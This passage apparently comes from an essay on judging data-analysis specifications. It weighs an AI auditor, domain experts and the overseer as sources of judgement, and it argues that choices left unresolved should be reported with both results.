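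A second model has no stake in the result and can judge hundreds of analyses in about an hour. It is a good choice for catching errors that textbooks agree on. But its standards come from its training and instructions. Bertran and colleagues told their AI auditor to act as a critical reviewer for a top journal, and they acknowledge that any definition of a "reasonable" analysis depends on the standards someone chooses. A regulator's standards might exclude different runs.

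Domain experts know things that neither the data nor a textbook contains, such as which blood marker is unreliable. Aczel and colleagues had peers judge whether each reanalysis in their project was statistically appropriate. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. The doctoral-level reviewers who judged AI analyses of immigration and other topics agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. Experts may also reject a sound method because it is unusual in their field. Asking several experts to rate options independently, which *ForkSCOPE* credits to a 2025 tutorial by Heyman and colleagues, at least makes the disagreement visible. AI can help, but there is some reason not to let it lead, because Brodeur and colleagues found in an experiment on checking the reproducibility of social science that AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led ones.

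The overseer may be unable to judge a method for calculating standard errors, but is the only one who knows what the answer is for. The company should count everyone if it wants to know how many qualified staff the course will produce, and no statistician can decide for the company whether that is what it wants to know. But the overseer may also want a particular answer. A training manager who decides whom to count after seeing both pass rates is selecting a result, even if every specification is sound, so the manager has to decide before seeing either rate.

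Some choices will remain open after all of them have been consulted, as with fatigue in the simulated data. Forcing a decision in these cases would hide real uncertainty. The report should give both results, identify the assumption that separates them, and describe the evidence that would settle the choice.
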